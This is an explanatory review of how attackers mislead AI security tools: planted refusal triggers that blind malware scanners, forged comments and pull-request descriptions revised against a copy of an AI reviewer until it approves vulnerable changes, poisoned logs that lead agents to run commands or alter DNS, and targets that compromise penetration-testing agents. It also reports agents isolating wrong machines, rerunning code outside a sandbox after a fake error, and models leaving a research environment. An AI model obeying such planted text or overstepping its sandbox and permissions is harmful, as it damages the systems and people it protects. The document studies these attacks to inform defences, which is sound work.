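Cohen argues that making a model more cautious gives attackers "a more reliable off switch". In the blocked cases he watched, the model was already finding the malware, so the filter cut off a correct answer. Three of the five model families he tried read the file without stopping.

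The looser safeguards that providers offer to security teams may not solve this problem, because they cover hacking and most of these triggers are about weapons. Tracebit had an exception from Anthropic that let it use Opus 4.8 for attacks, but text about biology still kept the model from gaining administrator access in every run. The exception might help when models refuse defenders' own requests, which is a different problem. For example, Claude Code refused when AppSec Santa (2026) asked it to explain part of the Shai-Hulud worm.

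Providers have good reason not to extend the exceptions to weapons, because someone with a security company's account could put a real request for weapons advice in a file and call it malware. A more promising change would be for the filter to judge a scanner mainly by what the model writes. A report that a file contains text about nuclear weapons doesn't explain how to build them, so the filter could let the report through even though the file looks alarming.

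ESET puts the responsibility on the deployer. It says that a lack of output should lead to further checks and that no model should be able to declare code safe on its own. The case for this is stronger, because even a model that never refused would sometimes fail to answer. Its provider could have an outage, or the file could be too large, as in the tests where scanners skipped packages. Deployers can also fix their own software without waiting for a provider. Reducing mistaken refusals would still be valuable, since each refusal creates extra work.

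### Handling a missing verdict

A missing verdict must never count as a pass. Software can enforce this by recording every item as malicious, benign or unexamined, and letting only benign items through. It also has to recognise every form of refusal. Frichette notes that Anthropic's models can report a refusal in a status field without writing any message, so a program that looks only for an apology would miss it. Checking only the status field can also fail, because a refusal written by the model itself may have a normal status. The safest method is to require an answer in a fixed form and treat anything else as unexamined.

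Cohen recommends sending unexamined files to conventional analysis, a sandbox (an isolated computer where the file can run safely) or a person. His own sample was easy to catch without AI. The package was supposed to contain only descriptions of data types, but it ran a script during installation and decoded and ran a large block of hidden code. Juraj Janosik, who leads AI work at ESET, told Help Net Security that such additional layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models.

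The software can also try the model again, but it should start a new conversation so that the old text doesn't cause another refusal. For code, it can submit a copy without comments, which would remove the triggers in Hades and GuardBreaker. A model from a different provider may succeed where the first one stopped, as in Cohen's test, but an attacker can include triggers for both models.

If a model refuses a batch of log entries, the software can find the entry that caused the refusal by repeatedly halving the batch. Suppose one entry out of 64 contains a trigger. The software submits each half separately, and the model analyses the half without the trigger. The software then splits the refused half in the same way, and isolates the entry after six rounds and 12 extra requests. By then the model has analysed the other 63 entries, and a person or a conventional rule can examine the isolated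 one.

Scanners should also look for the triggers themselves, checking both the original file and decoded text for suspicious phrases. In Tracebit's early tests, triggers still worked about 90% of the time after a simple encoding that models can easily decode. This suggests an exception to what Fetterman argues, which is that planted text of this kind is always detectable because it has to be in plain text.

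Holding every unexamined item adds to the review queue, and an attacker can make that queue much longer. If a scanner checks 10,000 harmless packages a day and 0.1% of them cause a refusal, the rule adds only ten packages a day. But an attacker could upload thousands of harmless packages containing text that triggers refusals, to hide the few malicious ones. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) described a similar attack, in which false alarms from a model's safeguards block legitimate users' requests. Frichette recommends an alert when refusals suddenly increase.

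A package scanner can handle such a flood by leaving the packages blocked until someone needs one. A SOC can't wait as long, because a log entry records an event that has already happened. It needs conventional rules to check the unexamined entries immediately, so that analysts see the most dangerous ones first.

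## Misleading context in code review and vulnerability detection

A model reviewing code can read all of it, detect a flaw and still approve the code because of the accompanying text. Reassuring comments in malicious scripts can mislead malware scanners in a similar way. A code reviewer, however, usually examines legitimate software and has to judge whether a change would later give an attacker access.

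Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which contains the changed lines of code, any comments among them, and a description of what the change does and why. Some reviewing models also receive reports from a static analyser, software that looks for flaws in code without running it. The comments, description and reports don't affect what the program does, but they can act as framing, which is a description around an item that changes how a model judges it.

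A reviewer can't ignore the text, because some of it is useful. Suppose a function reads from a memory address without checking that the address exists, and the program crashes if it doesn't. A comment says that all code that calls the function makes this check first. If the comment is true, the function is safe, but a model given only the function can't verify it.

### How framing moves a model's threshold

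Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, measured how framing affected six models. Each model judged 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 files in which developers had fixed them. The models saw every file under five prompts, for a total of 14,910 queries. One prompt was neutral, two suggested or stated that the file had a flaw, and two suggested or stated that it had none. The strongest "bug-free" prompt named a type of flaw and stated that the file didn't contain it.

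Under the neutral prompt, GPT-4o mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files, which looks excellent until one sees that it cleared only 3.2% of the fixed ones. A standard way to combine the two figures is

sensitivity + specificity − 1,

where sensitivity is the detection rate and specificity is the share of fixed files that the model clears. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that flags files at random scores 0, however many it flags. GPT-4o mini scored 0.972 + 0.032 − 1 = 0.004. The strong bug-free prompt cut its detection rate to 3.6% and raised the share of fixed files it cleared to 98.0%, for a score of 0.016. It went from flagging nearly everything to flagging nearly nothing, and could hardly tell the two kinds of file apart in either case.

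| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Fixed files cleared, neutral | Score, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, "bug-free" | Fixed files cleared, "bug-free" | Score, "bug-free" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2% | 3.2% | 0.004 | 3.6% | 98.0% | 0.016 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 31.6% | 0.000 | 8.5% | 94.8% | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 4.8% | 0.016 | 53.8% | 50.8% | 0.046 |
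| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 7.2% | 0.027 | 79.4% | 33.6% | 0.130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 4.3% | 0.017 | 75.5% | 45.1% | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 12.0% | 0.077 | 88.8% | 28.8% | 0.176 |

Every model's score rose under the bug-free prompt, and Opus 4.5's more than doubled, from 0.077 to 0.176. A model that flags almost everything scores close to 0 whatever its ability, because it almost never clears a fixed file. Moving its threshold towards the middle is enough to raise the score, so the increases don't mean that reassurance made the models better at finding flaws.

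A measure called d′ allows for this. It assumes that a model gives each file an internal score for how likely it is to be vulnerable, and that the scores for vulnerable files and fixed files form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the peaks is d′. On these figures, d′ rises from 0.54 to 0.66 for Opus 4.5 and from 0.23 to 0.57 for Sonnet 4.5. With about 250 files of each kind, both increases could be due to chance. So the framing mostly changed how high a file had to score before a model flagged it.

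The verdicts also don't show how often a model was right for the wrong reason. Alexopoulos and colleagues read the explanations for every correct detection. Under the neutral prompt, 54.0% of Opus 4.5's explanations named the actual vulnerability, which amounts to about 52% of all vulnerable files. Under the strong bug-free prompt, the share of all vulnerable files was about 55%. Sonnet 4.5's share rose from about 41% to 44%, although its detection rate fell by 22 points. The detections these two models lost were therefore mostly ones where they had not identified the actual vulnerability. The strong prompt named the type of flaw it said was absent, which may have helped the models find it. GPT-4o mini named the real flaw in only 8 of the 247 files.

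In a sample of 240 flags on fixed files, a quarter of these apparent false alarms pointed to a real but unrelated bug, and for Opus 4.5 the share was 57.5%. The scores in the table measure whether a model can tell a file from its repaired version, which is a stricter test than whether its warnings are worth reading. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), which presents a benchmark for security review of pull requests, addresses this by scoring the verdict and the diagnosis separately. It reports that results with identical verdict totals differed 2.5-fold in correctly explained rejections.

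### Authors, task wording and earlier verdicts

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) found the same threshold shift with other kinds of text. They kept the code fixed and changed its claimed author, the description of the task, or the claimed result of an earlier scan. Eight models judged 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their repaired versions, along with vulnerable Java and Python code.

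Task wording had the largest effect. When the prompt mentioned that clearing safe code avoids delays, Llama 3.3 flagged 10.6% of the vulnerable functions and 6.9% of the repaired ones. When the prompt instead mentioned the damage from a breach, the model flagged 45.5% and 43.7%. The score was close to zero both times, at 0.037 and 0.019. Across 48 such comparisons, Shahriar and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of detection came with about one extra point of false alarms.

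Most models flagged more code when it was attributed to a junior developer, but GPT-5.2 flagged more when it was attributed to a senior security engineer. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 flagged a vulnerable function only when it was attributed to the senior engineer, and it identified the real flaw in just two of them. The stated author affected detection of flaws that require following the program's state over time about twice as much as detection of flaws with a recognisable pattern.

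The researchers then forged the information that accompanies a code change, adding a well-known author, a remark about avoiding delays and a list of checks the change had supposedly passed. They didn't tailor the forgery to any model. The five open models each cleared between 75% and 97% of the vulnerable functions they had flagged without the forgery. Gemini 2.5 Pro cleared 45%, GPT-5.2 cleared 33% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cleared 16%.

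The 97% figure is for Llama 3.3, which barely distinguished vulnerable functions from repaired ones even under a neutral prompt, flagging 52% and 49% respectively. The result is still harmful in practice because changes the tool would have blocked now go through, but it is better evidence of how easily the model's threshold for flagging code shifts than of how well the model understands code.

### Descriptions revised until the reviewer approves

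In a second experiment, Alexopoulos and colleagues tested text that a real attacker could supply. They chose 33 known vulnerabilities in 20 open-source projects and wrote changes that undid the fixes. They submitted 17 of the changes to a private copy of a reviewer built on Claude Code and 16 to CodeRabbit, a commercial code review tool. The conditions favoured the defender because each project's history recorded the fix that the change undid.

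When the description only listed the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16. CodeRabbit accepted the other three because of a bug in its software. The researchers next tried fixed templates that claimed expert authority, declared the change correct or misdescribed its purpose. In 264 tests, the templates got one extra change accepted, and the tool rejected that change in all five repeats. Claude Code also rejected one change that it had accepted with the plain description when a template claimed that the change added the protection it removed.

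Descriptions that a model wrote for each specific change passed review far more often. If the copy of the reviewer rejected a change, the writing model revised the description to answer the objections, up to ten times. The first drafts passed in 15 of the 33 cases, and revisions raised that to 32. Each attempt cost less than $2 on average. For Strapi, a system for managing website content, the description included a false mathematical proof that nobody could get around the access controls, and the reviewer gave the change ten out of ten for security.

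Four of the 32 changes had passed even with the plain description, so persuasion accounts for 28 of the 29 that had not. A description also counted as successful once it had passed a single review. On resubmission, Claude Code accepted the successful versions 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. An attacker who prepared all 33 changes this way and submitted each once to the real reviewer could therefore expect about 23 to pass.

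Revising descriptions in response to feedback helped the attacker more than extra attempts alone. For the 17 changes that had needed revision, the researchers generated ten fresh descriptions each without feedback. At least one passed in seven cases, but none of those held up in all five repeats. In the Claude Code tests, the attacker used the same model as the reviewer, which may have made its arguments more persuasive. The researchers did not test whether the descriptions would convince a person.

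The only change that never passed used a function that runs text as code. CodeRabbit flagged that function every time, regardless of the change's description. But its fixed checks weren't always an advantage, because it sometimes tested whether code was safe by searching for the name of a protective function, and such a search can match even if the name appears only in a comment.

### Comments that fail and comments that work

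Studies disagree most about the effect of misleading comments. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs with one flaw each and added comments claiming, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. Eight models reviewed the programs. The comments changed detection rates by −4 to +5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 95% of the flaws without the comments and 94% with them. More elaborate comments were no better at misleading the models.

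A test of 100 programs that finds no effect can't exclude a modest one, especially for the weaker models. With the comments, Llama 3.3 missed 12 flaws that it had caught without them, and caught 11 that it had missed. That is a net change of one percentage point, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. Still, an effect as large as those on pull requests would have been obvious.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) got nearly the opposite result in a paper that shares the title *ALIBI* with Choi and colleagues' malware study. An attacking model wrote new functions for real software projects, each with the kind of missing check described earlier. Four detectors examined 125 of these functions: one built on GPT-4o, one on GPT-4o mini, and two on small models trained to find vulnerabilities. The attacking model read each detector's explanation, identified the assumption behind the verdict,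 and wrote a comment contradicting it. If that failed, it revised the comment up to five times.

Comments tailored to a detector's reasoning reversed 91% to 100% of its correct detections, depending on the detector. A fixed comment stating only that the address was valid reversed 3% to 17%. The code and the detectors were the same, so almost all of the difference came from tailoring the comment. About 30 queries were enough to reverse around 90% of correct detections.

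The form of the claim also mattered. Comments laid out as a step-by-step security analysis eventually succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% to 74% for invented reports from analysis tools and 69% for a plain one-line note. Invented test results succeeded only 46% of the time, apparently because the detectors did not treat passing tests as proof that code is safe. The GPT-4o detector did worst. It has several models debate each possible flaw, with one assigned to defend the code, and that model used the false comment as its argument.

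Wu and Nita-Rotaru don't report how often the detectors flagged safe code. If the detectors flagged most of it, as GPT-4o mini did in the earlier experiment, some of the detections they lost were only weak evidence that the code was vulnerable.

### False reassurance and false alarms

So far the misleading text has come from an attacker, but static analysers also make mistakes. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models treat these mistakes. They built an analyser for C and C++ that lists the risky operations in a function and notes which checks protect each one. They then falsified some of the notes, either to report that a vulnerable function contained the check it was missing (a false assurance) or to report that a repaired function lacked the check it contained (a false alarm). The study used 916 pairs of functions and eleven model configurations, for 16,572 audits in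 total.

True notes about the relevant operations raised accuracy by only about two points. False assurances substantially reduced some models' detection of vulnerable functions. DeepSeek's chat model caught 75% of these functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. Detection also fell significantly, by 13 to 19 points, for four of the seven models that Liu and Gao tested later. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven models, and sometimes raised it. The DeepSeek model correctly cleared 67% of repaired functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms.

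The models' answers suggest that this happens because a model told that a check is missing looks for it and usually finds it, while a model told that the check is there has a reason to move on. The DeepSeek model disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. It could have caught more of the false assurances, because when Liu and Gao asked it directly to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the claims in false assurances and 79% of those in false alarms.

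The pattern has exceptions. Alibaba's qwen-plus disputed false assurances somewhat more often than false alarms, and Kimi K2.6 flagged so many functions that neither kind of note changed its verdicts much. But averaged over the seven later models, false assurances shifted verdicts towards their claim by 16 points more than false alarms did. Liu and Gao specified this test before running those models, so the average is stronger evidence than the individual results.

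This seems to conflict with Shahriar and colleagues' finding that a false "vulnerable" verdict makes most models flag more safe code. The difference is probably whether the model can verify the claim. "This line lacks a check" directs it to a particular line, where it can find the answer, while "An earlier scan marked this code vulnerable" gives it nothing to look up, so it becomes more likely to flag the code.

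### Why the results differ

| Study | Code | Misleading text | Revised against the reviewer? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton | Invented programs, mostly 15–60 lines | Comments | No | No significant change |
| Wu and Nita-Rotaru | New functions for real projects | One fixed comment | No | 3–17% of detections reversed |
| Wu and Nita-Rotaru | Same functions | Tailored comments | Yes | 91–100% reversed |
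| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Changes to real projects | Fixed templates | No | No lasting success |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Same changes | Tailored descriptions | Yes | 28 of 29 rejections reversed |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Functions from real projects | Forged author, description and checks | No | 16–97% of detections reversed |
| Liu and Gao | C and C++ functions, mostly up to 150 lines | False analyser notes | No | Detection down by up to 19 points |

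Adaptation explains more of the difference between the studies' results than any other factor. Two studies compared fixed and tailored text on the same code, and in both the fixed text mostly failed and the tailored text nearly always worked. Thornton states that he tested only fixed comments, so his result agrees with the fixed-text results of the other two. It shows that a careless attacker will probably fail, but not that the reviewer is safe against an attacker who can test attacks on a copy of it first.

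Adaptation can't explain everything, because Shahriar and colleagues' forgeries were fixed too. False comments hardly affected Llama 3.3 in Thornton's study, but forged information about the code change reversed 97% of its detections in Shahriar and colleagues' study. The most likely reason is that the model was more confident in its initial verdicts in Thornton's study. Thornton's programs are short and many contain textbook flaws, of which Llama 3.3 found 72% with no prompting. On real functions, it performed close to chance. If framing shifts the model's threshold for calling code vulnerable, it will change verdicts on borderline code but not on obvious cases.

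The text also differed in content. Thornton's comments made claims about the code, while the forgeries also appealed to the downsides of delay, and that appeal by itself reversed 77% of Llama 3.3's detections. A model can check a claim about the code by reading the code, but this doesn't help with a reminder that false alarms are annoying, which is true but irrelevant to whether the code is safe.

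File length probably contributes, as it did when models checked malicious scripts. The median file in Alexopoulos and colleagues' first experiment had 707 lines. But none of the five studies varied length while holding everything else constant. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's fixed comment also mostly failed on functions for real projects, so simple comments don't fail only on short programs.

### Removing the misleading text

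The most direct remedy is to hide the text from the model. When Alexopoulos and colleagues removed only the description, the reviewers stopped accepting 16 of the 32 successful changes. Claude Code stopped accepting 12 of 17, but CodeRabbit only 4 of 15, because the attacker had also written the comments and the commit message, a short note stored with the change. When the researchers removed all three, the reviewers accepted only the four changes that had passed with a plain description.

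Thornton advises against removing comments because they can also help a model understand the code, but his evidence is thin. It comes mainly from a DeepSeek model whose detection rate was 93% with false comments and 89% without comments, a difference that could easily be due to chance according to his own statistical test. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did slightly better after he removed the comments. The concern is still reasonable, and Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject blanket removal for the same reason.

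They tested four less drastic defences. The table shows the share of correct detections that the attacker reversed, except in the last row.

| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG (GPT-4o mini) | VulTrial (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Instruction to judge the code first, then the comments | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100% |
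| Separate request that sees only the code | 49.6% | 0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
| Filter that removes claims the code can't confirm | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Instructions to distrust comments did little for three of the four detectors. The models often repeated the instruction and then accepted the comment anyway. The separate request worked perfectly for VulnLLM-R and hardly at all for VulTrial, whose later debate could overturn the first finding.

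The filter, another language model, looks best, but its row isn't directly comparable with the others because the attacker revised its comments against the other defences and not against this one. The rates also seem to be per comment, and the attacker had ten styles to choose from. If each comment independently had a 2.5% chance of getting past the filter, at least one of ten would get past it 22% of the time.

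### Adding findings and checking claims

Thornton added text to the models' input instead of removing it, by running a conventional static analyser and asking the models to verify its findings. Detection rose to 96.9%, and the models caught 27 of the 57 flaws they had previously missed. Reviewing the code both with and without comments, and keeping every finding from both reviews, caught 20 of the 57. A scan for suspicious comments caught none, because most of the misses were unrelated to the comments.

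The 96.9% is probably too optimistic. Thornton had confirmed beforehand that static analysis could detect every flaw in his set, so the analyser could supply the answer far more often than it would in practice. He also counted a flaw as detected if the model's reply contained certain keywords, which the model may have seen in the analyser's finding. He didn't measure false alarms, which matters for a method that tells the model what to look for.

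Liu and Gao checked the analyser's notes before the model relied on them. They used one request to compare each note with the code and a second to do the audit with a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. The method doubles the number of requests.

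They had first tried a simpler remedy, rewording each assurance as something to verify. This raised detection by 18 points on the functions they used to choose it, but by only about 7 points on a fresh set, a gain that could be due to chance. Shahriar and colleagues also found instructions unreliable. Their strongest warning cut the success rate of the forgeries from 33% to 9% against GPT-5.2 and from 45% to 6% against Gemini, but left it at 39% or more against every open model. Against Claude, the success rate rose from 16% to 25%.

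The strongest evidence supports keeping the attacker's text out of the security verdict altogether. Shahriar and colleagues suggest using the description afterwards to judge whether the code does what its author says, though they haven't tested this. VulTrial's failure suggests that this later step should be allowed to add concerns but not withdraw them. This rule will produce more false alarms, since some flaws are harmless for reasons that only the description explains, and a person would have to settle those cases.

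Real analyser reports need different treatment because they contain both alarms and assurances. Models already tend to check alarms about specific lines, so a reviewer can pass these on with less risk. In Liu and Gao's tests, deleting the assurances lowered detection by 10 points when they were true, so it is better to verify them separately. A report that appears inside a comment should not be trusted, since the reviewing software can run the analyser itself. According to Wu and Nita-Rotaru, conventional analysers could catch the flaws that their comments stopped the models from reporting.

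## Security agents that run commands

When a model mislabels an alert, someone can still correct the mistake. An agent that can run commands or change settings may do the damage itself. An attacker needs no password, because the agent already has permission to act. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), which concerns agents on supercomputers, calls an agent hijacked when something it reads makes it act outside its task, even though the user's account permits each action. For example, an engineer might ask an agent why a job in one project failed, and planted text in the job's log might lead the agent to open files from another project. If the engineer belongs to both projects, the computer may record only permitted activity.

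### From a blocked request to a stolen domain

SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes an attack of this kind that the security startup Tenet demonstrated at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026. The attacker sends a website a request that its Cloudflare firewall will block and log. The request's browser name contains a fake scanner report about the site's DNS records, which direct its web and email traffic. Later, an engineer asks an agent to review the logged errors and fix them. The agent reads the report and changes the records to fix the problem it describes, which lets the attacker redirect the traffic.

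The attack works only if five conditions hold:

1. **The agent reads the planted text.** A search that misses the log entry stops the attack, as happened in some of the Emerging Evaluations Project's tests.
2. **The model takes the text for a finding or a task.** A fake fault report suits an agent that is looking for faults to fix.
3. **The agent has a tool that can do the harm.** Tenet's agent could change DNS records. An agent that could only read them could have done no worse than give bad advice.
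4. **Nothing stops the action.** A person who has to approve DNS changes might notice that this one makes no sense.
5. **The action affects something important.** The same change in a disposable test account would do little harm.

Conventional security software is unlikely to stop the action, because it treats what the agent does as authorised. Tenet found 48 organisations, including six Fortune 500 companies, with a Cloudflare setup that might be vulnerable. It reported no attacks on them.

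Tenet also attacked agents connected to Datadog and Sentry, two services that collect error reports from software. Companies often leave the keys for sending these reports in their public web pages, and Tenet found more than 2,700 for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. In the Sentry attack, Sentry's AI agent, Seer, read a fake error report and presented the attacker's "fix" as its own finding. A coding agent acted on that finding and ran the attacker's program. A SOC that passes findings from a triage agent to a response agent with tools could have the same problem, because the planted text no longer looks like outside material when it reaches the response agent.

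### How often models run planted commands

Shah measured how often models accept a planted command as part of their task. *LogJack* contains 42 samples from five kinds of cloud log: application logs, error reports, software build output, account activity records, and logs from small cloud programs. Thirty-two samples contain a planted command, often disguised as a step from the company's repair instructions, and the other ten contain only ordinary material. The agent could read the logs and issue any command, but Shah's software intercepted the commands instead of running them.

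Each of eight models received every sample five times under each of three prompts, which gave 160 trials with planted commands per model and prompt. The table shows the results for a prompt that told the model it could run commands to investigate and fix problems.

| Model | Issued the planted command exactly | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command with harmless logs | Noticed the planted text |
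|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

As with false labels, a plausible story worked better than an order. GPT-4o always resisted one command marked as a system override, but always issued another that cited an invented company procedure. Devstral justified a planted command by saying "the resolution is documented in the logs".

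Some of these agents would be dangerous even without an attacker, because they issued dangerous commands when given harmless logs. Some of the harmless logs described repairs that someone had already finished, to test whether a model would repeat them. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs as with planted text, so only the commands it copied exactly from the planted text are good evidence that the attack worked. Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of trials with planted text and in none with harmless logs. The planted text probably influenced Sonnet 4.6, unless the logs containing that text described problems that called for more drastic repairs.

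Noticing an attack didn't always prevent harm. Gemini recognised that one command was suspicious and removed the web address the command would have sent data to, but then issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting in a live system.

A prompt that told the models to report problems without fixing them reduced exact copies to 30% for Llama and to 1.9% or less for the others. A third prompt told them to carry out any fix directly. Six of the planted texts were meant to make the models run an attacker's code. Under the third prompt, GPT-4o obeyed these texts in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22. Llama's count fell from 29 to 19, for unclear reasons.

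Google's commercial filter flagged none of the 32 planted texts and Microsoft's flagged one, although both detected the same texts outside a log. Amazon's filter did not inspect tool output.

Shah points out that real agents may have narrower tools, so the results are an upper limit on the harm, although a better-worded attack could exceed it. According to SC Media, GhostJacking succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the model that scored 0% in *LogJack*. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes Tenet as saying "9 times out of 10". If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true rate could be as low as about 55%, which is still far from zero.

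The gap may be partly because Shah's texts were fixed, while Tenet had one AI session revise an attack in response to another's refusals until it worked. The scoring also differed, since Shah's 0% counts only exact copies of a command. Tenet sells protection against hijacked agents, so it benefits from alarming results, but one successful demonstration shows that Sonnet's 0% doesn't mean it is immune.

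### Making a SOC block its own network

Some SOCs let a model block internet addresses or disconnect machines without human approval. In 2026 Nguyen introduced the term "actuator hijacking" for attacks that use log text to trigger such actions. The attacker again needs only to get text into the logs, and may aim to suppress detection, corrupt the record of an incident or make the SOC cut off its own systems.

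Nguyen tested eight attack scenarios on a working system in which a model read logs and controlled a firewall. Three succeeded without special defences, and one of them blocked the network gateway, the device that connects the network to the outside. None succeeded with the full defence. Eight scenarios on one system with one model are too few to establish a success rate, and even with no successes in eight, the true rate could be above 30%.

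The defence requires every detail of a privileged action to come from a trusted field in the log. In the web request described earlier, the agent could block the source address that the server recorded, but not an address mentioned in the browser name. This should stop an attacker from getting a victim's address blocked just by mentioning it. It wouldn't stop an attacker who sends the attack through a machine that the company needs, such as a shared gateway, because the server would then record that machine's real address.

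Agents also disconnect the wrong machines even when they copy nothing from planted text. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated break-ins each. The intruder stole a password with a phishing email, moved to other machines and tried to take data. The agent had 15 steps to read evidence, isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts.

| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Share of the incidents it acted in that had a wrong action | Average step of first action |
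|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

Barnes describes Sonnet 4.5 as better calibrated than GPT-5.2, but much of the difference comes from how often Sonnet did nothing. It took no action in 37.5% of incidents, which let the intruder continue, since every incident was a real attack within the simulation. When Sonnet did act, it made at least one mistake about as often as DeepSeek and Gemini. Depending on the model, agents checked trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their actions. The prompt listed every blocking tool with examples, which may have encouraged haste.

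Barnes planted text in all the scenarios and counted an attack as successful if the agent used a name or address that appeared only in that text. Text that fitted the incident succeeded 15% to 25% of the time, while crude orders succeeded at most 7% of the time. Agents took wrong actions much more often than this, so most of their mistakes probably didn't come from copying the planted text directly. An attacker might therefore need only to make an innocent machine look suspicious. The harm depends on which machine the agent chooses. Addington gives the example of a domain controller, the server that checks logins across a network. If an agent isolated it, everyone could be locked out, including the security team.

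### Penetration testers attacked by their targets

A penetration-testing agent looks for weaknesses to exploit, and it has to read whatever its target sends back. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, showed how a target could take advantage of this. They used CAI, an open-source framework from Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics. The agent contacted a web server, saw nothing unusual and fetched a page, which contained a disguised command and text saying that the page had a vulnerability. The agent reported that it had found a vulnerability, decoded the command and prepared to run it. The researchers intercepted the command before it ran. It would have given the server's owner control of the tester's machine.

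The planted command worked because it looked like the evidence the agent was searching for. CAI had labelled the page as data, but Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the label made the model trust the page more. They did not test this explanation.

The reported success rate of 100% means that each of the 14 versions of the attack worked at least once. Of 140 individual attempts, 128 (91.4%) succeeded. The researchers then added four layers of defence: a container to run the agent in, a filter on web pages, a block on writing scripts that unpack and run hidden commands, and checks on the model's input and output. With these in place, none of 140 further attempts succeeded.

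The 0% is weaker evidence than the 91.4% because Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning designed the filters with these attacks in mind and then tested them on the same attacks. One filter searched for a phrase that appears in at least two of the attacks printed in the paper, so an attacker could avoid that filter by rewording the page. They tested only one framework, and they call the defence fragile themselves.

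NVD's *CVE-2026-25130 Detail*, published in January 2026, records another flaw in CAI, affecting versions up to 0.5.10. OSV's *CAI find_file Agent Tool has Command Injection Vulnerability Through Argument Injection* explains that a hostile web page could cause the agent to use its file-search tool. CAI let this tool run without a person's approval because searching for files seemed safe. But the tool didn't check its inputs, so an attacker could use it to run other commands. The developers had written a fix but had not yet added it to the standard download when the advisory came out. Neither record mentions a real attack using the flaw.

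In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) tested CAI and 11 other open-source tools with seven models. They switched on optional sandboxes and filters, and assumed that the attacker controlled the target but knew nothing about the tester or the tool. Their attack contained no explicit instructions to the model. In one example, the target's website offered a program that seemed useful for the test. The agent downloaded it, inspected it, found nothing wrong and ran it, which let the attacker in. Pasquini and Bazyli write in *Red Teaming the AI Red-team* that an attacker with a good story doesn't need a prompt injection.

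This attack worked almost every time, even with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tool's design determined how much further the attacker could get.

| What the attacker could do | Tools affected, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Run code where the agent runs its commands | 12 |
| Use the agent to attack other targets | 12 |
| Steal secrets, including the keys that pay for the language model | 11 |
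| Compromise the tester's own machine | 10 |

Three of the tools had no sandbox, so the attacker reached the tester's machine immediately. Most of the others had a sandbox but weakened it, for example by storing secrets inside it or giving it unnecessary privileges. STRIX did best, because the attacker could run code inside its sandbox but found no reliable way to steal its secrets or escape.

A sandbox is also unreliable if the agent decides when to use it. In one of Pasquini and Bazyli's examples, a malicious program inside Claude Code's sandbox displayed a fake sandbox error, and the agent ran the program again outside the sandbox. Strict limits that the model can't lift would help even when no attacker is involved. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* describes how models that OpenAI was evaluating left their research environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems.

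Filtering a security agent's commands is harder than filtering in most other uses of language models, because penetration tests normally involve running unfamiliar programs and exploiting flaws. The filter must distinguish commands that attack the target from commands that attack the tester.

Logging in creates another risk that is hard to remove. *Pwning AI Pentesters*, a 2026 TROOPERS conference talk, describes a fake sign-in service that captures the agent's password. Many websites send users to another company's site to sign in, so an agent that refused to follow such links couldn't test those websites. A list of approved sign-in services would exclude the private ones that some companies run, and asking a person each time would slow the agent down. Testers can limit the damage by giving the agent only temporary accounts with few privileges.

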